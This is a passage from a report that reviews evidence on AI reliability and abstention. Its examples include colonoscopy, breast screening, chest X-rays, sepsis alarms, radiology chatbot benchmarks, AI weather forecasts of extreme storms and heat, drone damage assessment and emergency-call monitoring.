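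The fall persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but nobody had randomly assigned the doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free places with patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have shown whether they were rushing.

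Other details also make it harder to tell whether doctors lost skill. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as it would if their earlier rates had been unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that loss of skill in the comparison groups may have made AI look more useful than it was in some randomised trials. But a change in patients or workload could also explain lower rates both with and without AI, though the drop in the AI group could be chance.

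Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3%, though after adjustment the last figure was not significantly different from the first. Some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect on their skills.

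Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Loss of skill might therefore fade once doctors stop using the software. But at a Japanese hospital with AI in only half its examination rooms, performance in the other half did not decline over three years, according to *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025). That setting was closer to the Polish one, and the result is evidence against a general loss of skill, although three more years of experience could have hidden some decline.

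There is randomised evidence that using AI can worsen people's unaided performance in the short term, but none of it comes from professionals. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some online participants an AI assistant for 11 fraction problems and then removed it without warning. On the next three problems, they got 71% right, compared with 77% for people who worked without AI throughout. Those who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers got 65% right, and those who had asked for hints got 76%, but participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison wasn't randomised. The session lasted about 15 minutes and pay didn't depend on the answers, so the lower scores may reflect reduced effort more than lost ability.

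In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors can reasonably practise a task less once software does it reliably, provided they can still cope when it fails or misleads them. They recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to establish whether the loss of skill is real. A hospital that relies on its doctors as the fallback could keep such records without waiting for those trials.

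## Medical diagnosis

In diagnosis, doctors mainly use AI in the form of image-reading software, alarms that monitor hospital patients, and chatbots. Image-reading software gives each scan a score or a label, such as "suspected cancer", and often marks the image. A case is outside the software's validated range when the scanner, the image quality or the kind of patient differs from those in its validation tests, or when the patient has a disease that the software does not check for.

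Even an AI's most confident answers can be less accurate on images unlike those it was trained on. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, software tested on gut images with a different resolution from its training images was right on 85% of the quarter it was most confident about. When the researchers instead split one collection at random into training and test images, the software was right on all of its most confident quarter.

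### Breast screening in Germany and Sweden

German breast screening provides the strongest evidence that software can help patients by giving a result only when its confidence is high. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study involved 119 radiologists and used mammography machines from five manufacturers.

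In the German programme, two radiologists read every examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In PRAIM, the radiologists could choose to read with Vara MG, a commercial product with separate models for two jobs. One tags about 60% of examinations as normal and is tuned to miss few cancers. The other picks out the most suspicious 1.5% and is tuned to raise few false alarms. The radiologist first reads these suspicious examinations without help. If she finds nothing suspicious, the software shows an alert marking the suspected area, and she can change her assessment or reject the alert. The remaining examinations, roughly 40%, get neither a tag nor an alert, which is a form of abstention.

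When at least one of the two radiologists used the software, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were no more frequent with the software (37.4 per 1,000 women) than without it (38.3 per 1,000).

These rates are adjusted because radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the software. Some used it for examinations tagged normal, then switched to their old viewer for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this behaviour and had to change their analysis plan. They gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, judging by who read them and whether the software had tagged them normal. When they tried the same method on a pretend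 intervention with no effect, they found a difference of only 0.8%. That is reassuring, but the adjustment can't fully replace random assignment. Some of the researchers also list Vara, the software's maker, as their affiliation.

Radiologists found 45 cancers in the 262,055 examinations that the software tagged normal, or about one in 5,800. If nobody else had read those examinations, the cancers would have been silent failures. The software computed tags for every woman but showed them only in its own viewer, so detection rates with and without the viewer can be compared. Radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 normal-tagged examinations when at least one of them used the viewer, and 23 when neither did. They may have searched less carefully after seeing the tag. With the software, they spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. But the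 two rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could also explain the difference. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed will emerge only during the two to three years of follow-up.

The alerts caused little extra work, because radiologists saw them in fewer than one examination in 100 and only after reaching their own conclusions. In 260,739 examinations, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, accepted about half, and diagnosed 204 cancers as a result. Only about 9% of the alerts therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, less than the 12% of Epic's sepsis alerts that were correct. Nobody knows yet how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

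It is also unclear how much the extra diagnoses help patients. More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that is confined to the milk ducts and sometimes never becomes dangerous. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% less to read, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. The estimate assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did in the study, although a much larger share of them would contain cancer.

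Sweden's MASAI trial, unlike PRAIM, assigned women at random. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the trial involved 105,934 women aged 40 to 74. For half of them, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The other women had the standard two readers. At least one radiologist therefore read every examination, however low its score.

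The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Counting them is the closest screening comes to counting silent failures, though some were not yet visible on the original scan. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 and 93 cancers in groups of about 53,000 women each. The 12% difference could be due to chance, but the trial achieved its aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse.

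Other results favour the software more clearly. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, while 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers. AusDoc also reports 21% fewer large ones and 27% fewer outside the "luminal A" subtype, which is usually the least aggressive. These last figures come from subsets of an already small number of cancers, so they are less certain than the overall rates.

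The trial used version 1.7 of the software, Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1 on past examinations. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader with either version.

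Both programmes used the software under favourable conditions. It had one narrow task, at least one radiologist still read every scan, and the programmes kept records that would reveal many of the errors. In Germany, the thresholds also came from past scans representative of the same national programme. A hospital that installs similar software without these conditions can't assume the same results.

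### Abstaining on one finding at a time

A chest X-ray can show several problems at once, and software may be sure about one and unsure about another. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, summarises a study in *Scientific Reports* of software that can abstain on each finding separately. It gives every finding a probability p and computes the binary entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

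The entropy of a finding is highest, at 1, when the model gives it a probability of 50%. It falls to 0.29 at 95% and to 0.14 at 2%. If the entropy is above a threshold, the software leaves the finding to a radiologist. The researchers set either one threshold for all findings or one for each, based on the distribution of entropy on past images. Separate thresholds can keep a finding whose entropy is always high from making up most of the referrals.

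Researchers tested the software on four findings in a public collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. When it answered 70% of the time, its balanced accuracy rose by 0.07 to 0.09, and its balanced error fell by 25–36%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on images with a finding and the accuracy on images without it, so software can't score well by labelling everything normal. Withholding some answers also improved results when the researchers trained the software on one collection and tested it on another, which is a harder test than holding back images from the same source.

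The software leaves 30% of its predictions unanswered, and a radiologist needs to open an image if any of its four findings is unanswered. The work saved therefore depends on how often the unanswered findings fall on the same images. If they all did, 30% of the images would need a radiologist. If they were independent of one another, 76% would (1 − 0.7⁴).

Abstention can fail badly on other tasks. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) studied models that combine several types of patient data to identify medical conditions. The models often assigned low confidence to correct predictions and high confidence to wrong ones, especially for conditions with few examples. A confidence threshold would then refer cases the model had got right to a doctor, but not the cases it had got wrong. The usual measures can hide this problem because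 they average over all conditions. A hospital therefore needs results for each condition, including the rare ones, before it relies on a threshold.

An entropy threshold would also miss a confident mistake. A heat map, which colours the part of the image that supposedly supports the diagnosis, may not help doctors catch one either. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* describes tests of four models on thousands of chest X-rays. When the researchers removed information about the diagnosis, the models became worse at locating the disease. The models may therefore reach a diagnosis first and use it to place the map. If so, a map that fits the diagnosis is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

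### Alarms for hospital patients

A deterioration alarm calculates a risk score from a patient's record, including age, pulse, temperature and blood tests, and updates it repeatedly during the hospital stay. It alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. A case can fall outside the range for which the alarm was validated because the patient is unusual or because the hospital times or records tests differently.

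The best-known failure is Epic's sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model caught only a third of sepsis cases across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Its AUROC for separating patients with sepsis from the rest was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

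Part of the difficulty is that a hospital record reflects what doctors already suspect. If a doctor orders a blood culture because she thinks a patient has sepsis, a model can learn to raise the patient's score after such an order. The model then looks accurate, but its alerts can come after she already suspects sepsis. A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found that the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.87 for predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

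The 2021 results are for an older version of the model. The news site STAT reported that in 2022 Epic revised the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training addresses differences between hospitals, but it still gives the nurse no sign that a particular low score is unreliable.

### Chatbots and difficult scans

A chatbot's validated range is hard to define because doctors and patients can ask about any disease and leave out any detail. Developers often cite results on medical examinations, where each question contains the facts needed to answer it. Those results don't cover a case in which a patient uploads one slice of an MRI scan with no medical history.

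Early tests of chatbots on scans did not let them express doubt. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 50 difficult scans, each with a single clear diagnosis, and instructed them to output one diagnosis and no statement of uncertainty. Qualified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs with more reasoning (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

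One of the scans was of a patient with appendicitis. GPT-5's written reasoning went back and forth between two forms of intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next, then moved to Crohn's disease and returned to intussusception. A doctor who read this reasoning would know that the model had not settled the question, but one who saw only the final diagnosis would not.

RadLE 2.0, which the same laboratory at India's Ashoka University released in July 2026, measures doubt directly. For each of its 200 cases, participants either give an answer with a confidence rating from 0 to 4 or say "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence right answer earns full points, a high-confidence wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores 0. The panel of radiologists scored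 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of the 16 models scored 758.

A model can thus earn at most 10 points per case. Suppose one model answers all 200 cases with top confidence and gets 120 right. It earns 1,200 points and loses 800, for a total of 400. A second model answers only 100 cases, also with top confidence, gets 80 right and abstains on the other 100. It earns 800 points and loses 200, for a total of 600, so it ranks higher despite making fewer correct diagnoses.

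The real rankings also depended on the measure. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to that of the radiologists, but Claude Fable 5 had the highest confidence-weighted score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on a "handover" index, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it answers, and how well it passes uncertain ones to a specialist. Models with publicly available weights and models trained specially for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more, which fits the argument that models learn to guess from ordinary tests.

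Because this scoring has equal gains and losses, answering at top confidence has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If the middle of the scale works the same way, a model that is 55% sure would get its highest expected score by claiming full confidence, so the scoring would not reward an accurate percentage as the squared-error reward does. A 50% threshold is also far too low for many medical decisions, such as clearing scans, where the threshold in the earlier example was 98%.

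These results are provisional because, when The Decoder reported them, the laboratory had announced but not yet published a full paper with an analysis of errors and costs. The first version deliberately contained difficult cases, so its accuracy figures don't apply to routine scans, most of which are easier to diagnose. The Decoder also mentions an April 2026 study which concluded that 21 leading models were not ready for unsupervised clinical use. However, The Decoder reports that two medical AI agents, MIRA and AMIE, performed about as well as general practitioners in simulated consultations. Matching doctors on average doesn't show that either agent can recognise which consultations it should hand over.

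Radiologists are also an imperfect standard, earning just under half of the available points on RadLE 2.0. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), a Hebrew news report, describes research by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which professionals diagnosed difficult X-rays correctly only about 37% of the time but remained very confident. Sending a doubtful scan to one confident radiologist may therefore not be enough, and a second reader may be more useful than the first one's stated confidence.

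### When the right answer is missing

Multiple-choice tests can also show whether a model can detect questions it can't answer. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, tested twelve models on MetaMedQA, a set of medical questions they built. Some questions have no correct option, and others can't be answered from the information given. All twelve models had serious trouble detecting their limits, and gave confident answers even when the correct option was absent.

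A preprint from May 2026, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), repeated the test on 1,373 questions with a small older model and a much stronger newer one:

| Measure | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Expected calibration error (percentage points) | 27.6 | 6.2 |
| AUROC for right against wrong answers | 0.582 | 0.819 |
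| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The newer model did better on every measure, so the conclusion that language models lack this ability altogether is out of date. It still failed to detect about a third of the missing answers and over 40% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence on wrong answers remained high. Some of the gain in AUROC may come from its higher accuracy, since, as Servajean and Servajean showed, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more easily on an easier task. With only two models from one company, the comparison can't show whether size, training or something else made the difference.

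These abilities can also improve separately. The newer model's calibration error of 6 points could lead a hospital to conclude that its percentages are nearly trustworthy, but when a doctor asks it to choose between four wrong diagnoses, it still picks one about a third of the time. The doctor would do better to ask an open question, or to ask what information is missing before offering any options.

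Even in an exam, using a model's confidence to decide when it should abstain takes care. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tests language models on the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training. Each question has four options, and answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is at least 25%. But a model's probabilities for the four options add up to 100%, so the highest is always at least 25%, and a model that used them directly would never leave a question blank.

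The researchers therefore rely on the model's past accuracy instead of its confidence. They sort its answers on seven other exams into ten equal groups by confidence and calculate the accuracy of each group. If a new answer falls into a group that was right only 20% of the time, below the 25% threshold, the model leaves the question blank. They compare this policy with answering everything and with a perfect policy that submits only the right answers. A hospital could do the same with past cases, though it would need a much higher threshold.

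### What device regulators ask for

In the United States, software that analyses medical images to diagnose disease generally counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers a product from design to use. It recommends that makers describe the data they used for development and testing, and report performance for relevant groups of patients, with confidence intervals. It also recommends that the label explain the inputs, outputs and known limitations, and that makers describe how they will monitor performance once the product is in use. FDA guidance is not legally binding.

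A buyer could use such a label to work out much of a product's validated range. The confidence intervals are less useful to a doctor with a particular patient. Suppose a label gives a sensitivity of 90%, with an interval from 87% to 93%. The interval shows how precisely testing measured the product's average sensitivity. It is the same for a clear scan and a blurred one, whereas a competence signal has to differ between them.

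Monitoring matters partly because the products keep changing. During PRAIM, Vara updated its software ten times and the underlying models three times, so the study's results cover several versions. Vara also monitored the models' predictions live to meet European rules on surveillance after sale. For a product that tags scans as normal, useful monitoring would include the share of scans it tags and the number of cancers doctors later find among them. The share is available within days, but counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, takes years.

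Since 2016, US law has exempted some diagnostic software from the device rules. The software must give its recommendations to health professionals, must not analyse images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, an exempt program should also offer a list of options. The agency relaxed this in January 2026. It now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements when a program gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the program meets the other conditions.

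The exemption relies on the professional's ability to judge the software's reasons. A doctor can realistically do this when a program cites a dosing guideline, because the doctor can look it up. But a language model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and readers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues could barely tell from the explanations which answers were right. Those readers were not doctors judging medical advice, so a maker that wants to rely on the exemption could run the same test with doctors, using cases in which the recommendation is wrong.

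## Emergency management

Weather services use AI to forecast storms and heatwaves, disaster agencies use it to find damaged buildings in aerial photographs, and ambulance services have tested it on emergency calls. The events that matter most are the rarest in the training data. About five to seven tropical cyclones a year reach Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale, so four decades of global weather contain only 200 to 280. People also have little time to question an output. A dispatcher, for example, may have about a minute to recognise a cardiac arrest.

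A disaster can also cut off the data a system needs, as when a hurricane destroys weather stations in its path. Extra observations seem to improve forecasts. In 2021–25 the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) predicted storm tracks more accurately when US coastal watches or warnings were in effect. In *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) attribute this to more data, such as readings from aircraft that fly into the storms.

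Traditional, physics-based weather models start from current conditions and solve the equations of the atmosphere. AI weather models instead learn from past data how one state of the weather leads to the next. Either kind can produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts made with slightly different starting conditions or slightly different models. The spread between these forecasts is a competence signal because it shows how far off the forecast could be.

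### Storms missing from the training data

AI models tend to extrapolate badly, for reasons covered earlier. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this on hurricanes. They trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979–2015, leaving out every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centre, so this removed roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5. They then tested the model on 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure had fallen below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

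The model's forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a moderate Category 3 storm. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. A version trained on all the data predicted Lee's strengthening fairly well, though about a day late. So did a version trained with the strong storms but with just as many samples removed at random, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the weak forecasts.

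Sun and colleagues trained five copies of each version and ran each copy from 51 slightly different starting points, but this ensemble did not reveal the error. Every forecast for Lee from the version trained without strong storms began with the storm weakening. None of that version's forecasts for the 20 storms reached the observed minimum pressure, and the few that got down to 970 hPa did so only because the simulation had become unstable. Routine tests would not have revealed the problem either, because this version was about as accurate as the full one on global weather, weaker storms and the tracks of strong storms.

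The model did better when strong storms were missing from its training data for only one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. It still predicted strengthening for every storm tested in that region, and many of its forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Training on powerful storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure, did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them. The model's success seems to depend on whether something similar has happened anywhere in the training data. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to have the same weakness, but they tested only this one, and only on tropical cyclones.

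### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked at real events instead of altering the training data. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which a place on land was hotter, colder or windier than it had ever been in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can produce many heat records because each square of the map counts separately.

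One study compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than the physics-based model at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three AI models predicted wind better. For record-breaking weather, however, the physics-based model had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest in the first few days.

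The AI forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and they predicted too few records of every kind. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, as if the old record loosely limited what they could predict. The physics-based model's errors grew much less.

Part of this pattern would appear even in a perfect forecast of the average. The three AI models each give a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42°C, and the record is 39°C. The average is 38°C. On days that break the record, the temperature is 40 or 42°C, so a forecast of 38°C is 3 degrees too low on average. On days that break it by more than 2 degrees, the forecast is 4 degrees too low. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the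 record*, therefore argue that such growing errors don't prove that AI models can't predict unprecedented weather.

The ECMWF forecast is a single simulation of the weather rather than an average, so it does not smooth away peaks in the same way. Because choosing cases by their outcome can mislead, Zhang and colleagues also tested cases in which both GraphCast and the physics-based model had predicted a record. The physics-based model was still more accurate, though there were far fewer of these cases.

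The three AI models also belong to an "older generation", according to Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher quoted in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). Newer models produce ensembles of forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the heat of 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. The average of each AI ensemble was also closer to the record temperatures, with a typical error of 1.4–2.9°C, against 2.8–4.1°C for the physics-based ensemble.

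Forecasts of London's temperature on 19 July 2022 show how an ensemble can fail without warning. Four and a half days ahead, the AI and physics-based ensembles gave similar forecasts. As the day approached, the physics-based members converged on temperatures that were too low, and at both 36 and 12 hours ahead, all of them were below the actual temperature. A forecaster who took their agreement as a sign of reliability would have become more confident in a forecast that was too cool. The AI ensembles still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

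A simple statistical correction, of a kind many weather services use, removes part of the difference. After Wessel and colleagues adjusted the physics-based ensemble using its past errors, only 9–16% of records were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, about the same as for the AI models. But the adjusted ensemble predicted records too often, and the AI models still gave better probabilities overall.

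The results also depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues found 795,818 heat records in ECMWF's operational data and 622,799 in ERA5, its reconstruction of past weather, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI models had a clear advantage over the physics-based ensemble when checked against the operational data, but mixed results against ERA5. They also did better against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, though 50–52% of station records were still hotter than every AI ensemble member predicted, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of those misses probably occur because a forecast for a whole map square can't match every thermometer inside it.

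Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year, at lead times of two to ten days. When checked against ERA5, the AI models predicted heat and cold records, including those broken by a wide margin, better than the physics-based ensemble in almost every comparison. Their advantage on wind shrank for the more extreme records and longer lead times.

These results are compatible with the experiment on FourCastNet. A July record in London would be an ordinary summer day in many other places, so a model trained on the whole world may have learned from similar heat elsewhere. Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms worldwide from the training data, which is a much harder test. Both ensemble studies cover a single year, and neither tests extreme rainfall, so they don't show how AI models would handle an event that has no precedent anywhere in their training data.

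### Recent hurricane seasons

In 2025 the National Hurricane Center (NHC) used AI models in its live forecasting for the first time. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble predicted storm tracks slightly better than the official forecast in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and also beat it in the eastern Pacific from 48 to 120 hours ahead. Official Atlantic track forecasts had already set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024, so AI was not the only source of progress (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*).

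DeepMind's lead has continued in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The figures are provisional, come from a former NHC branch chief, and combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific.

Good track forecasts don't guarantee good forecasts of a storm's strength. Very strong storms are rare, but the large-scale winds that steer them are not. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, located about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. But it underestimated peak winds, and the spread of its ensemble members did not match its errors well. *WP-MIP* (2026), the plan for a project to compare AI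 and physics-based models, also mentions skilful track forecasts alongside large underestimates of strength.

The weakness varies between models. The 2025 Atlantic season had 23 episodes of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. DeepMind's forecasts of storm strength that season were about as good as the official ones. ECMWF's AI model predicted strength worse than a simple baseline built from past storms, according to Local 10. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that had cut this error by about two-thirds in tests on the 2025 season. The correction applies only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble that forecasters use to judge the range of outcomes.

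### A physics-based model as a second opinion

National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasters use AI and physics-based models side by side. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that they make different types of error, which helps forecasters see the full range of uncertainty. If an AI model shows a storm staying at Category 3 and a physics-based hurricane model shows it reaching Category 5, the disagreement alerts forecasters to uncertainty they might miss if they used only one of the models.

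A second AI model is a weaker check. Zhang and colleagues found that their AI models tended to go wrong on the same records, perhaps because they had learned from the same data. If three AI models all predict a modest heatwave, their agreement may therefore be little more evidence than a single model's prediction.

The physics-based model can also be the wrong one. Before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the main US physics-based model kept predicting a turn out to sea that never came, and its five-day track forecasts were off by more than 500 miles on average, according to Gizmodo. Slides from NOAA, the agency that runs the US weather service, show that DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were comparable to or slightly better than the official ones. When models disagree, forecasters know to look harder, but they still have to decide which to believe. The official forecasters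 did this well for Melissa. Four days ahead, they predicted that a major hurricane would cross western Jamaica, with a track error of only 11 nautical miles.

To check whether an AI forecast is too weak, a forecaster would do better with a physics-based model built specially for hurricanes than with ECMWF's. Chalumeau and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble got peak winds right to within 10%, but they judged it against ECMWF's own estimate of the weather. The NHC compared ECMWF's single physics-based forecast with its own record of each storm and found that the forecast had little or no skill at predicting strength.

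The physics-based second opinion may also rest on older data than the AI forecast it is supposed to check. AI models finish within minutes. For the forecast cycle that begins at noon Universal Time, the NHC publishes at 3 p.m., but the noon run of the main US physics-based model isn't ready until about 4 p.m., so forecasters take the previous run and shift it to match the storm's current position and strength.

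The National Weather Service advises the public to follow the official forecast instead of any single model, and Hogsett expects experts to remain necessary because no model is perfect. Erich Fischer, who worked on the study of records, told Tandon that its results were a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. The newer ensembles weaken the claim that physics-based models are always better on extremes, but there is still reason to keep both kinds of model, because one may reveal a failure that the other would not.

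### Damage assessment from the air

After a disaster, agencies need to know which buildings are damaged and how badly. Software can compare satellite or drone images with labelled pictures from earlier disasters, but each new disaster brings different buildings, terrain and kinds of damage. Benson and Ecker (2020), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Generalization for Robust Building Damage Detection*, tested two leading models for satellite images on disasters missing from the training data. Both did substantially worse than on familiar disasters. Results on familiar disasters also did not predict results on new ones, so the software with the best ordinary test score may not be the best for the next disaster.

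*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) describes how software was used to assess building damage in drone images after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. Drone teams at recent disasters had delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than experts on the scene could examine. The software assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes.

That figure shows that the software is fast enough, but not whether its labels were right. A drone image taken from overhead may show an intact roof on a house with a flooded ground floor. If the software labels the house undamaged and an agency uses the labels to decide where to send inspectors, the family inside could wait longer for help. Inspecting a random sample of the buildings labelled undamaged would show how often the software misses damage.

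### Emergency calls

Dispatchers can tell a caller how to start chest compressions if they recognise a cardiac arrest over the phone, but they miss some cases. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that monitored calls in Copenhagen. The software flagged 5,242 of 169,049 calls as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert for about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random.

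Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the confirmed cardiac arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The software on its own had caught more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did without alerts (85% against 77.5%), but its alerts did not clearly improve dispatchers' decisions. One reason may be that most alerts were for calls in which the dispatcher would have recognised the problem anyway. Dispatchers also had a reason to discount the alerts, because only 654 of the 5,242 suspected cases (about one in eight) were confirmed.

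The trial compared only calls that the software flagged, so it could not show whether the software helped or harmed patients whose cardiac arrests it missed. When the software missed an arrest, the dispatcher had to rely on the conversation alone. A dispatcher who had come to expect alerts might take the absence of one as a sign that the patient was not in cardiac arrest.

### Missed warnings and false ones

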